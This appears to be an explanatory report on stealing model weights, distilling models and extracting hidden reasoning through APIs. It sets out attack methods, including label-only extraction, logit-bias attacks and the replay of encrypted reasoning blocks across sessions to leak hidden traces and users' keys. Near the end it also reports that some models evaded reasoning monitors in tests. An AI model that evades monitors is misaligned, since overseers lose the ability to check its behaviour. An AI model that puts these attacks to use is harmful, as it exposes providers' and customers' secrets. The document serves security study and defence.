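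The attacker starts with one input labelled "dog" and another labelled "car" and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it finds a point on the boundary. It then moves along the boundary until the boundary bends, and records the point and the direction the boundary faces on either side. After collecting many bends, it groups those that come from the same unit and solves linear equations for that unit's weights. This gives the weights up to a common factor, whose sign determines the side of the bend on which the unit is active. The attacker finds the sign with a further test. Once the layer is complete, it treats that layer's outputs as the inputs to the next.

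The target network had 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. It sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 52% accuracy. The best earlier label-only attack had worked only on networks of up to four units. This attack took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine to recover the weights up to sign, and about 8.5 more hours to recover the signs. Most of the recovered weights were correct to at least 18 bits.

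An outsider couldn't have repeated this experiment through an API, though. For each layer, the researchers assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They calculated the direction of the boundary from the network's own weights, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate it from queries. They also skipped grouping the bends, which they expected to take weeks if done naively. So the experiment is good evidence that the labels contain the information, but weaker evidence that anyone could extract it.

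Later work has dealt with some of these gaps and found another. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that trained networks contain units that are on for nearly every input. A unit that never switches causes no bend, so the attack cannot recover its weights, but its output still affects every later layer. The number of queries needed to catch some units switching grew exponentially in deeper networks, which undermines the claim that the cost is always polynomial. Their remedy relies on the fact that a ReLU that is always on leaves its input unchanged, so the unit's weights merge with those of the next layer and the attacker can recover the combined effect from that layer's bends.

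In September 2026, the same three researchers carried out the whole attack using labels alone, which Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) describe in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* as the first such extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. (An updated version of the 2024 paper also includes a black-box demonstration, but on an artificial, untrained network with specially arranged weights.) The three researchers attacked four networks, trained on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. They recovered every unit except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, although these inputs were random noise, not pictures.

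The networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries each, and those with six took about 106 billion. The two extra layers added only 544 parameters but multiplied the number of queries by 20. Counting bits gives a much lower minimum. A four-layer network has 13,546 parameters, or about 217,000 bits at 16 bits each, and a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so the minimum is roughly 65,000 queries. The attack used about 80,000 times that many. For this kind of access, then, the bounds from information theory are a very poor guide to how many queries an attacker needs.

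Extraction will probably get faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow grouping step and reports speedups of several orders of magnitude on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

### Why transformers resist the attack

Ito and colleagues list four assumptions behind their attack: the attacker knows the network's architecture, the attacker can send any real numbers as input, the computer works at high precision, and the network consists of fully connected ReLU layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and all four assumptions typically fail for a secret transformer that callers reach through a text API.

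Discrete tokens are probably the most serious obstacle, as they were for the methods of Jagielski and colleagues. To find a tie between two logits, the attacker has to halve the distance between two inputs dozens of times, but there is no prompt halfway between "dog" and "car". Without halving, the attacker could find a prompt that makes two logits equal to many decimal places only by luck.

The geometry also differs because a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, multiply numbers computed from the prompt by one another. As a result, the logits are not linear within a cell, and the boundaries are curved even where no unit switches. Transformers also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), an earlier attack that used full numerical outputs, explicitly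 assumed that the network had none.

That 2023 attack also excluded smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bend to look for. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) has since extended extraction to GELU and SiLU, smooth functions common in language models, by using the fact that both are nearly straight outside a narrow region. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) covers several others, with attacks for both raw outputs and labels. A provider shouldn't count on any one feature of its architecture for protection.

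Random sampling gives some protection too, but only if the caller cannot turn it off. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by a small amount δ, and no other token is likely. The more likely token is drawn with probability of about 1/2 + δ/4. Even reducing the standard error to δ/4 takes about 4/δ² draws, which is 4 million for δ = 0.001. With deterministic decoding, one query identifies the more likely token. A very low temperature has nearly the same effect, since T = 0.01 makes the difference in logits 100 times as large and 400 draws are enough. A provider that wanted this protection would have to forbid very low temperatures as well as deterministic decoding, and customers who need repeatable answers would object.

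### Learning the distribution without the weights

An attacker may not need the weights if it can learn the probability of each text the model might generate. Two results in learning theory show when a manageable number of queries is enough for this, and they assume very different kinds of access.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) assume that the caller sees only text. The caller chooses the beginning of a text, and the model returns one random continuation drawn from its own distribution. A text-only API does the same at a temperature of 1 if it lets the caller write the beginning.

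Their theorem covers models of low rank. A model's rank is the rank of a table with a column for every possible beginning of a given length and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. If the rank is S, every column is a weighted sum of S well-chosen columns. For a model of rank S with O possible tokens and texts of length T, the algorithm's number of queries and running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it produces a copy within η of the original in total variation distance, meaning that the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts differ by at most η.

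The algorithm stores the beginnings that span the table and learns to move from one set to the next as the text grows by a token. Small errors would multiply at every token, so the algorithm replaces its current estimate with the nearest valid one at each step. Liu and Moitra also show that sampled continuations can replace exact probabilities of a distribution very close to the original. For models of this class, withholding log-probabilities slows extraction but doesn't prevent it.

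The class includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states. But Golowich and colleagues consider such models too simple to produce meaningful language. They use a similar table of logits instead of probabilities, and measurements on real language models suggest that this table is close to low rank. But their algorithm needs more access, because the API must return the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary for any beginning the caller chooses. They say many APIs support such queries, which seems overstated given that OpenAI returns at most 20 log-probabilities per position.

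Both theorems require more than samples, for good reason. Even a model of logit rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, in which one has to find a hidden set of bits from reports, some of them wrong, of whether their sum is odd or even. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm solves this problem from random samples. A text-only caller can do more than draw random samples, because it chooses the prompts, but neither theorem covers such a caller when the model has low logit rank.

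The second theorem's requirement also doesn't match measurements from a real model. The error of the best rank-d approximation must shrink like 1/d^C for some large constant C, but in OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that shrinks like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times as large, compared with 1.4 times if C were 2. Still, a simplified version of the algorithm learned to write readable children's stories from a model with 8 million parameters, using a rank of 4,000.

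Both algorithms let the attacker produce text similar to the original model's, but neither recovers its weights. The copy that Golowich and colleagues' algorithm produces need not even be a low-rank model. Of a provider's two possible losses, these algorithms therefore risk the same one as distillation.

### Subliminal learning

Sampled text can also carry information about the weights that is unrelated to the text's subject. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, the researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers alone. The student sometimes picks up the obsession and also shows it when nobody has asked for its favourite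 animal.

The explanation depends on the two models sharing their starting weights. Let these weights be θ, and suppose the teacher has moved a small distance d away from them, to θ + d. The student starts at θ and takes one small training step, of size η, that makes the teacher's sampled tokens more likely. On average over the samples, and ignoring smaller terms, the student's weights move by

η F d

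where F is a matrix that measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the token probabilities on the prompts used. To see whether this movement is towards the teacher, multiply it by d. The result is η dᵀFd, which is an average of squares and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, not in that direction at all. The calculation never mentions the subject of the prompts, so number lists can transmit a preference for cats if the weights that govern the two overlap.

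This argument applies only to one small step, averaged over many samples, and it doesn't predict how much of the trait the student acquires. It also gives no reason to expect the effect when the student starts from unrelated weights, because d is no longer the difference between the two models.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models in the GPT-4.1 family, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper also notes that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders cannot easily test that explanation on the GPT models.

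An outsider without a copy of the starting weights cannot apply the calculation, so the numbers are useless to them. But if a company fine-tunes an openly available model, keeps the result secret and sells text from it, a rival can download the same starting model and train it on that text. Filtering the text for sensitive subjects wouldn't reliably remove the relevant information, because a reader wouldn't recognise it.

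### Distillation from answers

An ordinary distiller trains its own model to give each token of the collected answers a higher probability. This requires neither shared starting weights nor precise probabilities. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or probabilities, while an unauthorised distiller usually has only the outputs. What the student then gains depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

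Sampled tokens are enough for distillation because training averages over them. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities p to the possible next tokens, and the student assigns probabilities q. If the distiller has all of p, each training step pushes the student's logits in the direction p − q. If it has only a sampled token, the direction is y − q, where y has a one for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere. The average of y over many samples is p, so both methods push the student in the same direction on average, though the individual steps are noisier with samples.

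The noise is smaller when the token is more predictable. The average squared distance between y and p is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the toy model with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, this comes to 0.49. When the teacher is 99% sure of a token and one alternative has the remaining 1%, it is only 0.02, and a single sample is nearly as informative for training as the full list. Much ordinary text is predictable, so withholding log-probabilities protects less against distillation than the figure of 9,900 draws suggests. This calculation doesn't give the number of queries that full probabilities would save a real student, because that also depends on the student's size and the choice of prompts.

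When an API samples at a low temperature or with a top-k limit, a student trained on its output learns the altered probabilities instead of the model's original ones. This is bad for an attacker who wants fidelity (a student that matches the model's outputs), but an attacker who wants accuracy (a student that does well on tasks) may prefer text without the unlikely tokens.

In a less direct method described in the Frontier Model Forum's brief, the distiller sends the same prompts to the teacher and the student and trains a third model to tell their answers apart. It then trains the student to produce answers that the third model cannot distinguish from the teacher's. This also requires only text. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the distiller can train on that too, but final answers are enough to copy many abilities.

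### Altering the text to spoil it for training

Distillers want the text itself, so some defences change it. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It shifts the server's sampling probabilities towards tokens that are likely under the teacher model but would harm a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know what student an attacker will use, so it uses its own small model as a stand-in. It first finds the direction of change in the stand-in's weights that would most increase its errors on some task, such as solving maths problems. It then moves the weights slightly in that direction and checks which tokens become more likely. Training on one of those tokens would tend to push a student's weights the same way. The server raises the scores of these tokens by an amount proportional to a setting, λ, and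 then samples as usual. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary sampling. A larger λ harms the student more but also makes the teacher choose worse tokens.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures this trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. At settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. This is a much better trade-off than a provider could get by raising the temperature. The teacher's loss of accuracy is still a serious drawback, because the provider usually cannot tell which customers intend to train a model, so all of them would get the worse answers.

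The damage to the student may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such defences fail if the attacker goes on to train the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Its experiments on antidistillation sampling used small models (a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters, a student of 0.5 billion and a stand-in of 3 billion) and three values of λ. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the teacher's text, so the provider can't spoil that stage. But it requires problems whose answers the attacker can check, which are common in maths and programming and much rarer in fields such as legal advice.

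An attacker who wants to measure probabilities can average out random noise over many draws, but not the consistent change that altered sampling makes. However many draws the attacker takes, they measure the altered distribution, and they cannot recover the original without knowing λ and the stand-in's preferences.

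## Should a model's reasoning be released along with its answer?

A reasoning trace consists of sampled tokens, just like the answer that follows it, so a provider that releases tokens still has to decide which ones to release. The reply T(θ, x, r) now has two parts, a trace z and an answer y. The provider can release both, only y, or y together with something computed from z.

### Four policies

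The most open policy is to release the full reasoning trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, can read every token it generates, so its full trace is always available. A provider that keeps its weights secret can instead release a summary of the trace or withhold the trace entirely.

The provider can also encrypt the reasoning trace and give the caller the encrypted text. The caller sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model, which does better on long tasks when it can use its earlier reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this saves the provider from storing traces and prevents callers from altering them.

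| Policy | What the caller can read | Can later requests use the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All of it | Yes, if the caller sends it back |
| Summary | A short account | Only what the summary contains |
| Encrypted block | Nothing | Yes, if the caller sends it back |
| Nothing | Nothing | Only if the provider stores the trace |

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine encrypted reasoning blocks with summaries and withhold the readable trace. OpenAI's summaries are optional, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

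OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning traces since it released its first reasoning models in September 2024. PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* quotes the reasons it gave then, which were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Monitoring is a reason to hide traces because of how models are trained. Developers train models to keep harmful material out of their answers, but they are wary of training the reasoning in the same way, because a model might then learn to leave its real plans out of the trace. Raw traces can therefore contain harmful material that the answer omits. In one test by Panfilov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmless advice on protecting cars from theft, while its trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A provider that released full traces would have to filter them or train the model to clean them up,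 and such training could make the traces less useful for monitoring.

### What a trace adds for a distiller

Suppose a distiller asks a model for 17 × 24. The answer is 408, and the trace might contain 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. A student trained on the answer alone has to learn to get from the question to 408 in one step, while a student trained on the trace can imitate three easy steps and learn how the teacher split up the problem. The trace also gives the student more text to learn from. A 12,000-token trace can carry up to 24 times as many bits as a 500-token answer.

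Summaries of a model's reasoning reveal some of that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries for 10,000 prompts, and trained a separate model to reconstruct plausible full traces from them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 68.4% on a set of maths problems after training on answers alone, and 76.0% after training with the reconstructed traces. Because the reconstruction used the answers as well as the summaries, the experiment doesn't show how much a provider would gain by withholding summaries.

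The benefit of restricting outputs also seems to depend on the task. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several defences that act on a model's output and found large differences between tasks. Even when a defence reduced student models' other abilities, they learned to write code just as well.

Hiding the trace makes parameter recovery slightly harder as well. A caller who sees only answers can estimate only the probability of each answer averaged over all the traces that might have led to it:

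P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all traces z

Suppose a model uses two lines of reasoning equally often, and answers "yes" 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The caller sees "yes" in half the answers, just as if the model had answered "yes" half the time after either line. The caller would need full traces to distinguish the two cases from responses to this prompt. Hiding the traces therefore conceals some information about the weights, but this benefit is minor because it is already very hard to recover a large transformer's weights from sampled text. The main reason to hide traces is to hinder distillation.

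### OpenAI's study of traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of November 20, 2026, describes an internal study of how much a trace adds to what customers already receive. OpenAI trained students from the same pretrained model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work, and wanted to know how much cyber ability each student gained. The baseline student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (its exchanges with other software). The other student had access to the teacher's exact traces.

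OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with exact traces usually did better than the baseline student after supervised fine-tuning, in which a student learns to reproduce examples. After further training, the baseline student did better at all but the largest computing budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that the further training was reinforcement learning and that the budget was for inference, the computation a student may use while answering. It likewise reports that the exact-trace student's advantage persisted at higher budgets.

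One possible explanation is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and does badly when it has to stop early. The result also fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can undo defences against distillation.

OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber ability. That seems reasonable for an attacker who can afford to run the student at length, probably the kind OpenAI worries about most. The study gives little reason to think that hiding the trace helps against a distiller who wants a cheap model. It also doesn't show whether summaries are safe to release, because the baseline student had them.

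Neither student recovered any of the teacher's weights. The study measured the transfer of ability, so it is evidence about distillation, not about weight recovery.

### How the encrypted blocks failed

A delimited-release policy that permits releasing the encrypted block also permits releasing the trace inside it, as with the encrypted backup of the weights. The trace is protected only because outsiders cannot decrypt the block.

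But the server can, and does whenever a caller sends a block back. The hidden trace then becomes part of the model's input, and the model's next reply, which the caller sees, can depend on anything in it. Secrecy therefore depends partly on the model not repeating the trace. Providers had trained their strongest models not to repeat it, but their smaller, cheaper models often lacked this training.

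In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted blocks outside the conversations that had produced them. A block worked in other sessions, for other users and, in most cases, with other models from the same company, so a weaker model could disclose what a stronger one withheld. The researchers inferred that each provider used a single key for all its blocks. There was at least one exception. No other Claude model could read blocks from Claude Fable 5, so it was evidently possible to tie a block to a model.

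On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens that the APIs had reported. This is good evidence that the researchers recovered most of the traces, but it doesn't confirm every word, because they couldn't compare the text with the secret originals. They estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI later stressed that nobody had broken its encryption. This is true, but the design was still flawed. The kind of encryption the providers used stops an outsider from reading a block or changing it unnoticed, but it doesn't by itself stop somebody from submitting an intact block in the wrong place. The providers also needed rules about who could return a block, to which model and in what conversation, and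 they had left out most of them.

Customers' own secrets were also exposed this way. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, which can include encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found sensitive information in 4.9% of the sessions. They recovered 62 API keys (which give access to paid software services) and 33 passwords from real users' sessions. Some of the sensitive information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The developers couldn't read the blocks, so they couldn't have removed it from them.

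It is less clear whether anyone used the flaw to train a competing model. When the researchers gave Kimi K3 the opening words of a Claude trace, it continued in a very similar style. But The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that the researchers acknowledge this "cannot causally establish distillation".

### Repairs and their costs

The most thorough repair that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to keep the trace on the server and give the caller only a random identifier for it. The caller then has nothing to decrypt, but the provider has to store every trace and run a more complicated API. Alternatively, the provider can bind each block to its context by including the user, the conversation and a fingerprint of all preceding messages in the data that the encryption authenticates. The server then rejects the block if any of these differ when it comes back.

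All three companies changed their APIs after the researchers alerted them, and the same attacks stopped working. Anthropic has since adopted a form of binding, which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documents. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, the API makes two checks:

- The current model must be allowed to read the block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 5 cannot read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1.
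- The instructions, tools and messages before the block must be the same as when the model produced it.

The first check applies to every account. The second applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, and some models don't run it at all. Exempting older accounts spares existing customers from rewriting their software but leaves many accounts with weaker protection.

OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, which it released in November. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the API now discards earlier reasoning if the caller edits the conversation's history, switches to an older model or changes the user account or organisation. Honest developers routinely do some of these things, such as shortening old results to save space. They may then get worse answers and pay for extra tokens while the model repeats its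 work.

A rule about reasoning has to cover every type of API object that contains it. OpenAI's first repairs, in August, bound one kind of block but didn't cover a feature that compresses long conversations into a different encrypted item. That item could also carry hidden reasoning, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI closed this second route only on October 23.

OpenAI has published two pairs of success rates for attempts to extract reasoning, each giving the rate before and after its latest changes. The rates come from internal tests in which automated attackers adapted their methods to the system's responses.

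| Reasoning the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is very large, but at 0.2%, 100,000 attempts like those in the test would still succeed about 200 times, compared with 54,000 before. The model and the safeguards both changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't isolate the effect of binding. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse extraction attempts and added classifiers to inspect inputs and outputs. An internal test can include only the attacks that its designers or their automated attackers come up with, and outsiders sometimes find others, as they did with the compression route.

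### The case for letting customers read traces

Customers have a good reason to want the traces that distillers want. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, points out that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing over a long task. A trace is often the first sign that the agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, the customer may notice only after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message. (O’Shei's account of OpenAI's study leaves out the mixed result, which would have helped his argument.)

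OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring reasoning among the company's layers of defence for autonomous agents, so OpenAI can hardly dismiss the case for letting customers do the same. The provider can compare an agent's reasoning with its actions, while the customer sees only the actions and perhaps a summary.

Providers reply that a distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. In OpenAI's example, a student model learns from harmless programming and security work, then helps with a cyberattack that its teacher would have refused to assist. That attack could harm people who never used either model. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than protecting the provider's revenue, but it depends on how much ability the hidden trace adds, which OpenAI's own study leaves in doubt at smaller inference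 budgets. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make copying more expensive or the copies worse.

Traces are also an imperfect check on an agent. OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors in some tests. Inc. Russia reports on OpenAI research showing that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. Some of the GPT traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered were hard to read. These limits make a trace less valuable to customers, but even an unreliable warning can be worth having if they would otherwise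 get none.

One compromise between releasing the full trace and releasing only a summary is to rewrite the trace before release. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates this approach. A rewritten trace could give customers more detail than a summary, but they would have to trust that the rewriting had kept the passages they need to check the agent.

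A provider could also run a monitor on the hidden trace and tell the customer only whether the monitor raised an alarm at each step. This releases at most one bit about the trace per step, which is almost useless to a distiller. But the provider may not know what the customer's agent is supposed to do, so the monitor might recognise an attempt to steal a password and still miss that the agent was about to pay the wrong supplier.

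## What do log-probabilities add?

A caller could eventually learn everything that log-probabilities reveal by drawing enough samples, but a single log-probability can replace thousands of samples. The values are also precise enough for a caller to recover part of the weights with ordinary linear algebra.

### Why the logits fill so little space

If a model's hidden state is a single number, g, and its output projection matrix W is the column (2, 1, 0), its three logits are always 2g, g and 0. When g is 1 they are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier toy model, and when g is 3 they are 6, 3 and 0. Every response lies on the same line in three-dimensional space, so a caller who sees a few responses can work out that the hidden state contains only one number. The direction of the line also reveals W, but only up to scale, because W = (4, 2, 0) with g halved would produce the same logits.

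Real models have the same property. LLaMA 7B computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 hidden numbers, so its logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 32,000-dimensional space. Carlini and colleagues turn this into an attack. The attacker sends n prompts, p₁ to pₙ, and writes the logits for each prompt as one column of a matrix Q. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, and their lemma concerns the rank of Q:

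rank(Q) ≤ h, and rank(Q) = h if W and the matrix of hidden states both have rank h

To prove this, let H be the matrix whose columns are the hidden states g(p₁) to g(pₙ). Each column of Q is W times one hidden state, so Q = W · H. Every column of Q is therefore a linear combination of the h columns of W, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h. If H has rank h, its columns span all h dimensions, so the columns of Q span the column space of W. If W also has rank h, that space has h dimensions, so Q has rank h.

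An attacker can therefore keep adding prompts until the number of independent directions stops rising, and that number is h. Rounding errors complicate the count because they push each response slightly out of the slice. The attacker handles them with singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how far the responses extend in each direction. The first h singular values are large and the rest are tiny, so the attacker finds h by looking for the sharpest relative drop from one value to the next.

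Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models with hidden sizes from 768 to 8,192. For five of them, their estimate was within one of the true size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 and concluded that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Recovering the last layer

The same decomposition reveals W itself, up to an unknown factor. The attacker keeps only the first h directions and multiplies both sides of Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ by V. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the result is:

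U · Σ = Q · V = W · (H · V) = W · G

Here G = H · V is an h × h matrix. The attacker can calculate U · Σ but doesn't know H, so it learns W only up to G. To check the method, Carlini and colleagues looked up the true W of each open model and chose the G that gave the best match. The remaining error in a typical weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for randomly chosen weights.

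No further queries can determine G completely, because of a symmetry in the model. For any invertible matrix S with h rows and h columns,

(W · S⁻¹) · (S · g) = W · g

A model with last layer W · S⁻¹ and hidden states S · g therefore gives the same logits as the original. Carlini and colleagues prove that suitable changes to a transformer's earlier layers can produce such hidden states. Most current models restrict the choice of S, however, because a normalisation layer just before W scales every hidden state to a fixed length. S must then preserve lengths, which only rotations and reflections do. In LLaMA 7B, this restriction reduces the number of unknowns in G from 16.8 million to about 8.4 million.

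Using this restriction takes much more work than finding G's size. Hidden states of fixed length lie on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the attacker has to find the ellipsoid that fits the logits. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size h, so doubling h multiplies it by 64. Carlini and colleagues got this method to work on a model with 14 million parameters.

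Two kinds of extra information could remove the remaining ambiguity about W. One is the hidden states, which an embeddings API may expose. The other is the number format in which a provider stores its weights. If each weight in W has only 4 or 8 bits, probably only one version of the matrix has all its entries among the permitted values. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

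### From five log-probabilities to all the logits

The attack so far assumes that the caller sees every logit, which production APIs don't allow. Carlini and colleagues fill in the missing ones with logit bias. A log-probability is a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, so the difference between two log-probabilities is also the difference between the two logits. Suppose an API returns the five highest log-probabilities and the top token is R. The attacker adds a bias B to some other token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. If z stands for the original logits and y for the log-probabilities the API returns, then:

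z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens of the toy model with logits 2, 1 and 0. A bias of 3 brings the hidden third token to the top. The API then returns log-probabilities of −0.41 for it and −1.41 for the first token. The formula gives −1.41 + 0.41 + 3 = 2, which is the difference between their original logits.

Each request reveals four new logits, so recovering the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding the hidden size, h, takes fewer, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens and can use the same tokens for every prompt. The attacker can also make the model repeat one token by giving it a large bias, and keep four other tokens in the top five by giving them a smaller one. Each position in the reply then works as a new prompt without requiring another request.

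Strict limits on the bias don't stop the attack. Suppose an API returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. A bias of −1 on an unlikely token removes some of its probability and shares it among the others, so the top token's log-probability rises slightly. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on the third token raises the first token's log-probability from −0.41 to −0.35. If y and y′ are the values before and after, the third token's probability is:

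p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

This gives 0.09, the correct value. The method reveals one token per request and is less precise than the first because it measures a very small change.

### Logit bias alone

An API that accepts logit bias but returns only text still leaks the logits. At a temperature of zero, the server returns the token with the highest logit after adding the bias. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the server returns it, and the bias at that point equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest original logit. In the toy model, the server returns the third token once its bias passes 2. The attacker finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, like the caller who asked whether a secret weight was at least x. If the gap can be anything up to 100, finding it to within 0.001 takes about 17 requests.

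A better version sets biases on many tokens in one request. OpenAI's API accepted up to 300. When the API returns one of these tokens, the attacker learns an inequality between that token's logit and each of the others, and many such inequalities narrow down all the values. Carlini and colleagues measured the precision of each method and the number of queries each one needed.

| What the caller uses | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
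|---|---|---|
| Bias and top five log-probabilities, one kept as reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Bias and top five log-probabilities, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of 0 or −1 and the top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Bias only, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Bias only, many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Bias only, many tokens with better-chosen biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In theory, the second method is more efficient than the first because it extracts five logits from each request instead of four. In practice, it is numerically unstable and the attacker has to repeat requests.

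Without log-probabilities, the best method needs about 15 times as many requests as the best one with them, and that number can't fall much. Under some simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues find that their method is within a factor of two of the minimum set by the number of bits a reply can carry. The label-only attack on image classifiers came nowhere near as close.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

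Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models that were on sale on January 1, 2024. OpenAI gave permission beforehand and later confirmed that the attack had found the correct hidden size for all five. The researchers published only the sizes of retired models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
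| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They didn't extract W from the last three, to protect the models. All of these models are old, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, so the prices are historical. They show that a caller could once buy precise numbers from inside a commercial language model for less than the price of a meal.

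In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reported the same leak. They collected nearly 6,000 full responses from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty responses would inflate the count. The guess may be right, but the powers-of-two argument is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536.

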